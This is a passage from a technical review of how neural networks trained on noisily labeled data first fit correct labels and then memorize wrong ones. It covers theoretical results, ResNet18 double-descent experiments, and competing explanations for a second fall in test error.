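A second theorem shows why memorization takes longer. For a network to give outputs that differ by δ on two inputs ε apart, its weights must move a distance roughly proportional to δ/ε from their starting values. The weights must therefore move far to fit a wrong label in the middle of a tight cluster of correctly labeled examples.

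The proof relies on the network's output being very sensitive to weight changes in a few directions and much less sensitive in all others. The correct labels line up with the sensitive directions, and the label errors mostly do not. When Li and colleagues measured the sensitivity of a network with about 270,000 weights on 10,000 pictures of airplanes and automobiles, only 10 to 20 directions had more than a tenth of the greatest sensitivity.

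Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin object that the clusters are unrealistic. Under this assumption, each mislabeled example has several clean ones at practically the same location (at least five at a noise rate of 20%), which is often not true of real datasets.

### A convolutional network with signal and noise patches

In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, Han, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) object to the proof by Li and colleagues for a different reason. That proof keeps the weights close to their starting values, where a network behaves almost like a linear model and learns no new features. Han and colleagues wanted a model in which the network learns features, and they wanted to follow training until the loss is close to zero.

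Each input in their model has two patches of d numbers. One patch is the signal, yμ, where μ is a fixed vector and y is the true class, +1 or −1. The other is a noise patch, ξ, of random numbers with standard deviation σ that don't depend on the class. The input is like a photograph with an animal on one side and random clutter on the other. Each label is then flipped with a probability below one half. The two classes can have different flip rates, but the formulas below use a single rate p.

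The network is small and convolutional, so it applies the same filters to both patches. Each filter is a weight vector w. The network takes the inner product of w with each patch and sets negative results to zero. Half of the filters add to the score for class +1 and the other half to the score for class −1. Training changes only the filters.

Each training step changes a filter only by multiples of μ and of the n noise patches in the training data. At any time, a filter is therefore

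w = w₀ ± γ μ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ρᵢ ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²

where w₀ is its starting value and the sign depends on the class it supports. The signal coefficient γ measures how much of the common pattern the filter has learned. The noise coefficient ρᵢ measures how much it has stored of the clutter in example i. Averaged over the relevant filters, and up to a small error, they determine the network's output on the training data:

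output × given label ≈ γ + ρᵢ for a clean example

output × given label ≈ ρᵢ − γ for a mislabeled example

The network predicts the given label when this product is positive. It therefore memorizes a mislabeled example when ρᵢ overtakes γ.

#### The condition on signal and noise

The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d), is the length of the signal divided by the typical length of a noise patch. The theorems require n × SNR² to stay between two positive constants as the model gets larger.

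The quantity n × SNR² also appeared in the earlier comparison of shared and individual directions. With A = ‖μ‖² and B = σ²d, the condition n(1 − 2p)A > B becomes n × SNR² × (1 − 2p) > 1. The constant differs for the convolutional network because each filter responds to only some of the patches. The simulation by Han and colleagues used 100 examples, 2,000 numbers per patch, a signal of length 20 and 10% flipped labels, and its n × SNR² was 20. Under their update rule, the signal coefficient of an active filter would initially grow about eight times as fast as a noise coefficient.

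The theorems also assume small starting weights, a small learning rate and a noise rate below a certain constant. The strictest assumption is that d is at least on the order of n². For a dataset with as many pictures as CIFAR-10, this would mean about 2.5 billion numbers per patch, while a whole CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072.

#### Two stages of training

Theorem 4.1 describes the end of the early-learning phase, at step T₁. Every signal coefficient is then larger than every noise coefficient. The network fits all the clean examples and predicts the true class for all the mislabeled ones, so R is 1 and M is 0.

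Theorem 4.2 describes a later step, when the average training loss has fallen below an arbitrarily small value chosen in advance. The network still fits all the clean examples, but it has also memorized mislabeled examples that make up at least a fixed share of the training set. For these, the noise coefficient has overtaken the signal coefficient. The test error is at least p/2.

The change happens because the clean examples contribute less and less to the gradient once the network fits them, while the mislabeled ones still contribute strongly. The signal coefficient can shrink for a while, but it never falls below zero. In the filters that support a mislabeled example's given label, its noise coefficient can only grow. The loss also cannot approach zero without memorization, because any example whose given label the network does not predict has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69.

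Han and colleagues also prove that stopping early, at T₁, gives a test error of at most exp(−d/(Cn)) for some constant C, which is tiny when d is on the order of n². Every clean example then has a loss below log 2 and every mislabeled one has a loss above it, so a cutoff at log 2 would separate them.

A standard deep image network behaved much as the theorems predict when trained on the airplane and automobile images of CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. Its agreement with the wrong labels first fell, then gradually rose to 100%.

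### Does memorization have to hurt on new inputs?

The lower bound of p/2 depends on an unusual choice of test data. Each test input contains the correct signal, but its noise patch is copied from a training example, with fresh noise added. At a noise rate of 20%, a fifth of these patches come from mislabeled examples. Once the network has memorized them, each one pushes the prediction toward the wrong label it had in training. That label is also wrong for the new input in half of these cases, which gives an error of 10%.

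Han and colleagues chose this setup to imitate misleading features that occur in both training and test data, such as a background that appears in many photographs. The theorem therefore shows that memorizing these features raises test error when they recur, but not that test error rises on entirely new inputs.

Other researchers have studied new inputs in nearly the same model. They ask when a network shows benign overfitting, which means that it fits the wrong labels and still predicts well. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove that the answer depends on

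Q = n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d)

They measure test error against noisy labels, so the best possible value is about p. If Q is above a certain constant, the error is at most p + exp(−Q/C), where C is another constant. If Q is below a lower threshold, the error is at least p + 0.1. With two classes, noisy error equals p + e(1 − 2p), where e is the error on clean labels. This means e is close to zero in the benign case and more than 10% in the harmful one.

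Q can also be written as (n × SNR²)² × d/n, which equals 8,000 in the simulation by Han and colleagues. That simulation falls outside the theorem by Kou and colleagues, because the theorem requires n × SNR² to be small. But new noise patches barely overlap with stored ones when d is so much larger than n, so the network in the 2025 model would probably classify most new inputs correctly even after memorizing the wrong labels.

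In the setting that Kou and colleagues study, the network doesn't fit correct labels before wrong ones. The loss falls at about the same rate on every training example, whether its label is right or wrong, because the individual noise patches dominate from the start. So n × SNR² determines whether the network fits correct labels first. Test error can still end up near its best possible value, since Q determines whether fitting the wrong labels does any harm.

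At a low signal-to-noise ratio, a network can generalize poorly even when every training label is correct. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a network whose filters square their positive outputs, which changes where the boundary between benign and harmful overfitting lies. Ordinary gradient descent reaches a low training loss, but the test error is at least 24% because the network stores the clutter instead of learning the signal. Flipping a few randomly chosen labels, with a new choice at every step, brings the test error close to zero, because the changing flips limit how much of the clutter the network can store.

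Results for linear classifiers are also mixed. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) describes conditions under which a classifier fits all its noisy labels and its test error still approaches the noise rate. But *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the setting it studies, any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many examples to get close to the best possible error, while one trained with early stopping needs only polynomially many.

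*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that most results on benign overfitting in neural networks assume far more numbers per input than training examples. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have more training examples than numbers per input, so these theorems don't cover them.

None of this work derives a second descent in test error. The theorem on linear classifiers does not cover test error after memorization, and Theorem 4.2 gives only a lower bound on it, without showing a peak or a later fall.

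Recent experiments suggest that some networks can fit wrong labels with almost no rise in test error. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labeled CIFAR-10 pictures, plus 1,400 pictures of automobiles labeled "cat" or "dog" at random. In small or shallow networks, test error on cats and dogs eventually rose as the network fitted the automobiles. In large, deep networks, test error reached its lowest point after the network had fitted all the automobiles, and barely rose afterward. The pattern was similar when cats and dogs with random labels replaced the automobiles.

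Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also solved a model in which this can happen. The model scores a new input by its similarity to each training example, measured by a fixed function called a kernel. With many examples and dimensions, the kernel behaves like the sum of two parts. A linear part captures the common rule. The other part acts only between an example and itself, so it can fit an individual label without changing predictions on new inputs.

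If the self-similarity part is too weak, the linear part has to fit some of the random labels, and test error is lowest before training ends. If it is stronger, test error keeps falling until the model has fitted every label. At the boundary between these two cases, fitting every label gives a lower test error than any other kernel in the family reaches at any stopping time. But the kernel is fixed in advance, so the model cannot explain how training would lead a deep network to this balance.

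## ResNet18 trained for 4,000 epochs on noisy CIFAR-10

Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs. Their experiment is the best-known evidence that test error can fall again after memorization has raised it.

The networks differed in size because they had different widths. Each convolutional layer applies a set of small filters to the picture, and the four groups of layers in these networks had k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters. The standard ResNet18 has k = 64, the largest width in the experiment. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of k, so a network with k = 16 has about a sixteenth as many as the standard one.

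Training used Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, with a fixed learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 128 pictures. A full run took about 1.6 million steps. Random cropping and mirroring changed the pictures each epoch, but every version of a picture kept the same given label. The label noise was symmetric, at rates of 0%, 10%, 15% and 20%.

At 20% label noise, the three outcomes described earlier corresponded to how well a network could fit its training labels. Small networks, whose test error only fell, could not fit all the labels even after 4,000 epochs. Medium-sized networks, whose test error fell and then rose, only just reached near-zero training error by the end. Large networks reached it well before the end, and their test error peaked at about that point before falling again.

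In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment at 20% noise. ResNet18 could fit all the labels once its width k reached about 18, which gave it only about 8% of the standard version's weights.

At 10% noise, test error could be lower at the end of training than at its first minimum, so stopping when it began to rise could produce a worse network. At 20% noise, Nakkiran and colleagues found the hump in test error with Adam and also with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a variant of SGD that carries momentum from one step to the next, and with three ways of changing the learning rate over time.

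Recent replications show the same hump but differ on whether training through the second descent is worthwhile. *Two Speeds of Learning* used nearly the same recipe and found a larger hump at 20% label noise than at 10%, and no hump without noise. In *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025) started from a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet. At 20% noise, its test error fell until epoch 12, rose until epoch 41 and then fell until training ended at epoch 1,000, but it never got back below the first minimum. Starting from random weights gave a similar curve with a later first minimum. The hump was larger at 60% noise and absent at 0%.

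### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran and colleagues propose that test error peaks when a network can only just fit all its training labels. To make this precise, they define the effective model complexity of a training procedure T as the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

EMC(T) = max { n : average training error of T on n examples ≤ ε }

The procedure includes the network, the training method and the number of epochs, so training for longer raises the EMC. Suppose a network can fit 20,000 noisy examples in 50 epochs and 80,000 in 500 epochs. If the training set has 50,000 examples, the EMC passes the size of the training set somewhere between epochs 50 and 500, and test error should peak around then.

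Under the hypothesis, raising the effective model complexity (EMC) lowers test error when the EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples, and can raise test error only when the two are close. This would account for the three outcomes, because small networks never get near this critical point, medium-sized ones reach it at the end of training, and large ones pass through it.

Several other results are consistent with the idea that test error peaks when a network can only just fit its training set. When a different training method made networks fit the labels later, the peak also came later. Added label noise and random cropping make a training set harder to fit, and both moved the peak toward larger networks. Even adding correct data can increase test error, since a network that easily fits a small dataset may only just fit a larger one. In a translation experiment, some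 networks did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000.

But the definition is loose. Nakkiran and colleagues have no principled way to choose ε. They use 0.1, which is hard to interpret when labels are noisy. At a 20% noise rate, a network can reach that training error after memorizing only half of the wrong labels. At 10%, a network that predicts the true class of every picture also has a training error of 0.1, so it would count as fitting the data without memorizing any wrong labels. They also don't specify how far the EMC must be from the number of examples to count as "well" above or below it.

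#### Why the peak might come there

Their explanation is that at the critical point, effectively only one model fits the data. By analogy, only one straight line passes through two given points, so if one point is wrong, the line tilts and its predictions are off almost everywhere. A more flexible curve can pass through the wrong point and still follow the correct trend elsewhere. Similarly, a network that can barely fit its training labels may have to distort its predictions on many other inputs to fit a wrong label. A network with spare capacity can fit the same labels in many ways and may find a less harmful one.

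Nakkiran and colleagues trained groups of five networks, each with its own random draw of 15% wrong labels, and classified each test picture by a vote of the five. Voting reduced errors most near the critical size. This suggests that many errors there depend on which labels happened to be wrong, because such errors differ between the networks and voting can cancel them.

Mathematicians have proved versions of this explanation for linear models, where the peak appears as the model grows. It is less clear that the explanation applies to a peak that appears during training. A wide ResNet18 has many ways to fit its labels throughout training, so the explanation would also have to assume that training can reach only a few of them in a limited number of steps.

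*When and how epochwise double descent happens* (Stephenson and Lee, 2021) offers a counterexample to the idea that the hump in test error comes simply from passing the point where the network can fit its labels. Stephenson and Lee trained ResNet18 in the usual way and, at different epochs, replaced the last layer's weights with an estimate of the values they would reach if only that layer were trained to the end. If the idea were right, the modified networks should have shown the hump too, but it disappeared at every noise rate tried, up to 40%. With noisy labels, the test error was also lower than after ordinary training. Stephenson and Lee attribute the second descent to useful features that a network learns slowly.

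Kubo and colleagues' networks give the EMC account mixed support. The deepest one matches it, as its test loss peaked around the time it finished fitting the wrong labels. The two shallower ones, whose test loss never recovered, match it less well.

### How far a wrong label spreads

The work on benign overfitting showed that memorizing a wrong label raises test error only if it also changes predictions on new inputs. The size of this effect can vary.

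Suppose there are two classes, far enough apart that the nearest neighbors of any new input all belong to its true class. A random 20% of the training labels are flipped. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is wrong whenever that label is wrong, so its test error is about 20%. A classifier that takes a majority vote of the five nearest examples is wrong only if at least three of the five labels are flipped:

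10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

Its test error is about 5.8%. With 15 neighbors, it would be about 0.4%.

The voting classifier also memorizes less. A mislabeled training example counts as one of its own five neighbors, so the vote gives the wrong label only if at least two of the other four are also flipped, which happens about 18% of the time. The memorized fraction M is therefore about 0.18 for the voting classifier and 1 for the copying classifier.

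But a classifier can memorize wrong labels without increasing its test error. A third classifier copies the stored label if the input is identical to a training example and otherwise takes a vote of five. It memorizes every wrong label, so M is 1, but its test error on new inputs is still 5.8%.

As a rough guide, the test error that memorization causes is

p × M × s

where p is the noise rate and s measures how far a memorized label spreads. More exactly, s is the share of the inputs closest to a mislabeled example for which the classifier predicts the wrong label because of that example. For the copying classifier, s is 1. If s fell from 1 to 0.25 while M stayed at 1, the error at 20% noise would drop from 20% to 5%. A second descent therefore does not require the network to forget the wrong labels.

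#### Which of these do networks resemble?

Some networks come close to copying the label of the nearest training example. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) sorted CIFAR-10 into animals and objects, then relabeled 30% of the cats as objects, which made 3% of all labels wrong. After training to zero training error, a wide ResNet classified roughly 30% of the cats in the test set as objects, even though no label identified cats, and did about as well as usual on other animals. Nakkiran and Bansal prove that a nearest-neighbor classifier behaves this way and conjecture that networks that fit their training data perfectly do too.

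If classes are well separated, copying the label of the nearest training image would give a test accuracy equal to the share of correct training labels. In the MNIST runs by Baygorrea and Gomes, final test accuracy was about six percentage points above that share at 20% and 40% noise and closer to it at higher noise rates, so the wrong labels affected test predictions nearly as much as they would under copying.

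Gamba and colleagues measured the spread more directly. They made altered copies of each training picture by removing more and more of its fine detail, then checked how the prediction and the loss changed. Small alterations changed the loss most sharply in networks that could only just fit their labels, especially around mislabeled pictures. In much larger networks, the loss changed very little, and the networks confidently predicted the wrong label for all but the most heavily altered copies of a mislabeled picture.

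This is surprising if one expects large networks to confine each wrong label to a tiny region around the mislabeled example. *Fit without fear* (2021) compares that idea to raisin bread, with small pockets of error surrounded by correct predictions. The result may still fit that idea, because an altered copy is far more similar to its original than a new photograph is. A pocket can be large enough to hold all the altered copies and still contain hardly any test images.

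Gamba and colleagues explain the lower test error of large networks as a trade-off. These networks give wrong predictions around mislabeled pictures, but their correct predictions around clean pictures, which are more numerous, become more stable. To test this, they mislabeled 80% of the pictures in 20 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. As the networks got larger, test error on the other 80 classes rose and then fell again, but test error on the 20 noisy classes did not fall again.

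For each mislabeled picture, Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, found the clean pictures with the most similar outputs in the last hidden layer and checked whether most of them belonged to the mislabeled picture's true class. As the networks got wider, the share of mislabeled pictures for which this was true closely followed test accuracy. In a wide network, a cat labeled "truck" tends to produce outputs similar to those of correctly labeled cats, so a new cat's outputs will usually be closer to one of theirs than to the mislabeled cat's. They compared fully trained networks of different widths, so their results do not show whether the same thing happens over time in a single network.

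### How much noise produces a hump

Stephenson and Lee varied the noise rate in small steps from 0% to 10%. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with SGD at four widths and repeated every setting ten times with different starting weights and wrong labels. Networks with k = 4 or k = 32 had little or no hump at any noise rate. The table shows the results for the two wider networks.

| Noise rate | Standard width (k = 64) | Wider (k = 92) |
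|---|---|---|
| 0% | No hump | No hump |
| 2.5% | Small hump, lowest error at the end | Small hump, lowest error at the end |
| 5% | Hump, lowest error at the end | Hump, lowest error at the end |
| 7.5% | Hump, lowest error before the end | Hump, lowest error at the end |
| 10% | Large hump, lowest error at the first minimum | Large hump, lowest error at the first minimum |

The hump at 2.5% noise was about as large as the normal variation in test error between epochs, so it could easily have gone unnoticed in a single run. Stephenson and Lee describe the altered examples as randomly labeled. Some of those labels may be correct by chance, so the share of wrong labels may be slightly lower than the table's rates.

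These results imply that early stopping loses accuracy only at intermediate noise levels, where training past the first minimum in test error eventually produces a better network. With less noise, test error keeps falling, so there is no early minimum. With more noise, the first minimum is the lowest test error of the run, and the second descent only partly reverses the earlier rise.

The band's upper limit was higher for the wider network. It may also depend on the training method, since Nakkiran and colleagues, who used Adam, found the lower error at the end of training at 10% noise. *Instance-dependent Early Stopping* (2025) describes a second accuracy peak higher than the first as typical of low noise rates, and uses CIFAR-100 with 10% wrong labels as its test case. At 20% noise, Iwase and colleagues' network did better at epoch 12 than at any other point up to epoch 1,000, although a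 longer run might have changed that.

Nakkiran and colleagues concluded that early stopping helps only when a network can barely fit its labels. The later study's results for wide networks at 10% noise contradict this. Those networks had more capacity than they needed to fit their labels, yet they still reached their lowest test error at the first minimum.

The band is hard to use on a new dataset because the noise rate is usually unknown and a difference of a few percentage points can change the answer. Waiting also takes a lot of training. In the run by Iwase and colleagues, the network trained more than 80 times as long and ended with a worse result.

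### Peaks without added noise

In these experiments, test error showed no clear hump over time when ResNet18 was trained on CIFAR-10 without added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues did find peaks in test error without added noise when they compared fully trained networks of different sizes. They found them for two kinds of image network on CIFAR-100 and for translation networks, but saw no hump over the epochs of a single run in the same settings. Gamba and colleagues also found the peak across network sizes on CIFAR-100.

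A dataset with no added noise can still contain wrong labels. Stephenson and Lee left CIFAR-100 out of their experiments because it has many more wrong or ambiguous labels than CIFAR-10. Some of the peaks on CIFAR-100 could therefore come from label noise that was already in the data.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the hump comes fundamentally from a mismatch between the data and what the network can easily learn, and that wrong labels are just a convenient way to create that mismatch. If a fixed rule decided which labels to change, a perfect classifier could follow the rule and make no mistakes, so strictly speaking the labels would contain no noise. But if the rule were too complicated for the network to learn, the changed labels would have the same effect as random errors and should produce the same hump. Stephenson and Lee's results weaken this argument somewhat, because they saw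 no hump below about 2.5% noise, and the EMC hypothesis, as they read it, predicts one at every noise rate.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions how much the peak over network size matters in practice. It argues that we should not expect the peak in networks trained with early stopping, and that this may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally don't find it. In at least one case, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 without added noise, the peak remained even when Nakkiran and colleagues stopped every network at its best epoch.

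*Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (2022) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 while keeping the overall length of its weights fixed. Test error had a clear peak early in training with 20% label noise, and a much weaker one even without added noise. Raising the learning rate made the peak more distinct up to a point, but at still higher rates test error stayed at the peak instead of falling again.

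## What happens to clean and mislabeled examples as test error falls again

When test error falls a second time, the network could be forgetting the wrong labels, limiting the damage they do, or learning something new. A single test curve can't show which, so Kubo and colleagues tracked clean and mislabeled examples separately, in runs long enough to include a second descent.

### Separate curves for clean and mislabeled pictures

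The three networks were fully connected, so every neuron took input from every neuron in the previous layer. The largest had six hidden layers of 512 to 2,048 neurons, the middle one had four hidden layers and the smallest had two. The learning rate was 0.00001, a tenth of the rate in the best-known ResNet18 experiment. The largest network trained for almost ten million steps and the other two for almost a hundred million.

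Kubo and colleagues measured loss and accuracy on the mislabeled pictures against both the wrong labels and the true ones. All three networks began by fitting only clean examples, which reinforce one another early in training. The two larger networks started to fit the wrong labels at about epoch 100, and the smallest at about epoch 300.

Test loss fell again only in the largest network, starting at about epoch 7,000. The network's loss on the wrong labels also fell slightly during this second descent, so it did not recover by forgetting what it had memorized.

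Test loss leveled off in the middle network and rose in the smallest, although both eventually fitted the labels about equally well. Kubo and colleagues match the three networks to the large, medium and small ones in the ResNet18 experiment, but the match is loose because test error in that experiment rose in medium-sized networks and fell without rising in small ones.

That comparison also mixes two measures, because Kubo and colleagues date the second descent by test loss. Suppose a network misclassifies 40 of 100 test pictures and gives the true class of each a probability of 0.01%. These mistakes add about 3.7 to the average loss. If the network later makes the same 40 mistakes but gives the true class 1%, they add only about 1.8, so test loss falls a lot while test accuracy stays at 60%. A second descent in test loss may therefore mean only that the network has become less confident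 in its mistakes.

### How the two groups separate inside the network

A frog labeled "truck" looks much like any other frog, yet a network that has memorized the label must call one a truck and the other a frog. To see where their paths diverge, Kubo and colleagues compared the activations (the outputs of the neurons) in each hidden layer. For each class, they averaged the activations over the clean pictures and, separately, over the mislabeled pictures that truly belonged to that class. They then computed the cosine similarity of the two averages:

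similarity = (C · W) / (‖C‖ ‖W‖)

where C is the average for the clean pictures and W the average for the mislabeled ones. The value is 1 if the two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 if they are at right angles. For a layer with three neurons, averages of (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0) would have a similarity of 6/10, or 0.6. The published curves average this value over the ten classes.

The similarity fell during training in all three networks, most of all in the layers closest to the output. In the two larger networks, the drop began around epoch 1,000, just as the loss on the wrong labels started to fall steeply. In the smallest, both changes came around epoch 30,000, and the two groups separated much less.

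Test pictures showed a similar split in the two larger networks. The average activations for correctly classified test pictures were very close to those for clean training pictures of the same class, while the activations for misclassified test pictures were closer to those for mislabeled training pictures. Kubo and colleagues conclude that the network has developed separate pathways for the two groups.

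Some of this separation is unavoidable. A network cannot give two frog pictures different labels unless their activations differ somewhere before the output, and Kubo and colleagues give this as the likely reason for the separation. The result for test pictures also follows partly from how the groups were chosen. The network classifies both misclassified test frogs and memorized mislabeled frogs as something other than frogs, so we would expect their activations to be similar in the last layers.

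Two other findings are bigger problems for the idea that separation causes the second descent. In the largest network, separation began around epoch 1,000, but test loss kept rising for another 6,000 epochs. The middle network separated the groups about as well as the largest, but its test loss never fell a second time. Separation is evidently not sufficient for a second descent, though it may be necessary.

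#### One very active neuron

During the second descent, one neuron in the second hidden layer of the largest network became far more active than the rest, whatever the class of the picture. Kubo and colleagues defined a "large activation" as one more than 10 times the root mean square of the other activations in the layer. The strength of this neuron's activation varied with the true class of a picture but hardly at all with the given label.

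They suggest that this neuron helps compress the general patterns into a small part of the network, leaving the rest free to store wrong labels. They did not test this by switching the neuron off. The smaller networks also developed large activations, but only shortly before their training ended at epoch 1,000,000. A second descent might have followed with longer training.

### Isolation: wrong labels stop affecting other pictures

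Test error late in training has roughly two parts. One is the error the network would make even without memorized labels, e₀, and the other is the error that memorized labels cause:

test error ≈ e₀ + p × M × s

Here p is the noise rate, M is the memorized fraction, and s is how much a memorized label spreads to new inputs. If M stays high during the second descent, either s or e₀ must fall.

In the isolation account, s falls because the network keeps the wrong label for one particular frog but stops applying it to other frogs. Kubo and colleagues interpret their separate pathways this way.

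Gu and colleagues also argue for isolation, but in their account a mislabeled cat picture stays among the correctly labeled ones in the last hidden layer. Kubo and colleagues argue that it moves away from the others and that a new cat picture doesn't move with it. Either arrangement could make s small, but the distance between clean and mislabeled pictures of the same class would be small in the first and large in the second.

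As evidence, the researchers measured the share of mislabeled pictures whose nearest clean pictures mostly belong to their true class. They compared this share across network widths, not over training time. In small fully connected networks trained on 4,000 MNIST digits, it was about 70% near the test error peak and at least 85% in the widest networks. In five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, it dipped near the peak and recovered to about 60% in wider networks.

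In ResNet18, by contrast, the share fell to zero once the network was wide enough to fit its labels, and it stayed there in wider networks even though their test error fell. The nearest clean pictures to a cat labeled "truck" were trucks. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts their hypothesis, but they point out that their wide convolutional networks were about 5% more accurate than ResNet18 on noisy data. That is at least consistent with the idea that keeping mislabeled pictures among their true class helps.

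Kubo and colleagues attribute the disagreement to network size. Their fully connected networks were much larger than those Gu and colleagues used, and they report further experiments that support this explanation. The ResNet18 result also fits their version of isolation better, since the mislabeled cats there have clearly moved away from the other cats.

Neither study measured s. The average activation of a group of pictures shows where the group lies in a layer, but not how many test predictions would change if the wrong labels were different.

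### Late learning: the network is still fitting useful patterns

Test error could also fall because e₀ falls. Some correct labels are hard to fit, and some useful patterns take a long time to learn. If the network is still learning these after most of the damage from memorization is done, test error can fall even if s doesn't change.

#### Which test pictures the network gets right

Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, looked at which test pictures a network classified correctly at different times. They call a picture forgotten if the network was right about it at epoch e but wrong at the end of training. If F is the share of forgotten pictures and L the share that the network was wrong about at epoch e but right about at the end, then

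final accuracy = accuracy at epoch e + L − F

A network could classify 60% of test pictures correctly both at its early peak and at the end of training, even though it had forgotten 15% of the pictures and learned a different 15% in between. From the accuracy curve alone, it would look as if the network had relearned the pictures it forgot.

In some experiments with label noise, many of the pictures that the network forgot while test accuracy was falling were never classified correctly again. Most of the pictures it gained during the second rise in accuracy were ones it had previously got wrong. This is evidence against isolation as the whole explanation, because pictures that the network began to misclassify when it memorized nearby wrong labels should be classified correctly again once those labels are isolated.

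Stern and colleagues also looked at the training examples that still had a high loss during the second rise. They report that most of the examples the network was memorizing at this stage had correct labels, and conclude that it was learning difficult general patterns alongside the details of mislabeled pictures.

That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because at a noise rate of 20%, clean examples outnumber mislabeled ones four to one. They could make up most of the late-fitted examples even if the network fitted both groups at the same rate. The learning rate schedule may also explain part of the fall and rise in accuracy. In the runs with label noise, the learning rate fell gradually and then jumped back to 0.1 every 40 epochs, and such a jump can undo some of what a network has learned.

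Versions of a network from different stages of training seem to contain different knowledge. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, Stern and colleagues combined the final network's predictions with those of earlier versions, chosen because they correctly classified pictures that the network later got wrong. Test accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 59.0% for a single network with early stopping. However, averaging versions saved at regular intervals gave 66.5%, so most of the gain didn't depend on choosing versions this way.

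#### A linear model with slow features

Stephenson and Lee show how late learning can produce a hump in a model simple enough to solve. It is a linear model trained by gradient descent on squared error. The training inputs vary a lot in some directions and only slightly in others. Let λ be the variance along one direction, η the learning rate and t the number of steps. The share of that direction still unlearned is

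u = (1 − ηλ)^t

so the model learns high-variance directions first. Stephenson and Lee assume that label noise affects only these directions. The test loss is then an average over all directions of the following terms:

noisy direction: u² + (σ/λ)(1 − u)²

clean direction: u²

where σ is the strength of the noise. The u² term is signal that the model has yet to learn, and it shrinks during training. The other term is noise that the model has learned, and it grows.

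Suppose there are only two directions, a noisy one with λ = 2 and a clean one with λ = 0.01, and that η = 0.1 and σ = 1. The table shows the sum of their contributions to the test loss.

| Step | Noisy, fast direction | Clean, slow direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 1.32 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

The total loss falls while the model learns the signal in the fast direction and rises as it fits the noise there. It falls again when the model starts to learn the signal in the slow direction. The damage from the noise remains, because the fast direction still contributes 0.50 to the loss. If the noise is four times as strong, the loss is 1.66 at its first minimum and 2.00 after unlimited training, so early stopping gives the better result. Stephenson and Lee found the same pattern in ResNet18 as they raised the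 noise rate.

Heckel and Yilmaz proposed a similar explanation in 2020. As Stephenson and Lee summarize it, each feature in a linear regression has its own early minimum in test loss, and a hump appears when these minima come at different times. Giving each feature a suitable learning rate lines up the minima and removes the hump. In the two-direction example, a learning rate 200 times higher for the slow direction would make both directions learn at the same speed. The loss would then reach a single minimum of about 0.40 after seven steps, lower than at any point in the original run. Heckel and Yilmaz also derived similar effects for a two-layer network and observed them in a five-layer convolutional network.

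The linear model's weak point is its assumption that the noise lies mostly outside the slow directions, because there is no obvious reason why random label errors would be distributed this way. Earlier analyses usually assumed that the noise was spread evenly over all directions, and Stephenson and Lee note that test error then has no hump over training time. The model also predicts that the hump disappears in sufficiently large networks. Stephenson and Lee did not observe this in ResNet18, although their networks may have been too small.

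They tested the idea on real pictures by removing fine detail from the CIFAR-10 training set. They broke the pictures down into principal components, which are patterns ordered by how much of the variance between pictures they account for, and kept only the largest. The hump in ResNet18's test error shrank as they removed more components, and it vanished when 100 of the 3,072 were left, which still accounted for 90% of the variance. The network could still fit the training labels, but its test error was higher than with the full pictures.

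We would expect this result if fine detail contains the slowly learned patterns behind the second descent. But the network had to memorize wrong labels without using fine detail, which could change how far the influence of those labels spreads. The experiment therefore also fits the isolation account. The paper gives the noise rate as 10% in one place and 20% in another, so the actual rate is unclear.

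### Smoothness: the function changes less between training pictures

Gamba and colleagues propose that test error falls again when the network's function becomes smoother. A network with spare capacity can fit the same labels with fewer sharp changes, which makes its predictions more stable around clean images.

They measured sharpness by how much the loss changes when the picture changes slightly:

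J = average over training pictures of ‖∂L/∂x‖

where L is the loss on a picture x. They trained convolutional networks of different widths for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, leaving out random cropping, weight decay and other methods that might affect smoothness. In networks wide enough to fit all the labels, J rose and fell during training, as test error did. In narrower networks, neither test error nor J came down again within 4,000 epochs. ResNet18 gave similar results with a more usual training recipe.

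But a fall in J doesn't necessarily mean that the function has become smoother. For cross-entropy loss, the slope ∂L/∂x equals the sum over classes of

(predicted probability − target) × (slope of the class score with respect to x)

Once the network predicts a training label with near certainty, the first factor is close to zero. J can therefore become small just because the network has fit its labels, even if its class scores still change sharply from one picture to the next. Gamba and colleagues largely avoid this problem when they compare fully trained networks of different widths, because they also measure sharpness on altered copies of the training pictures. Their results over training time, however, use only the original training pictures.

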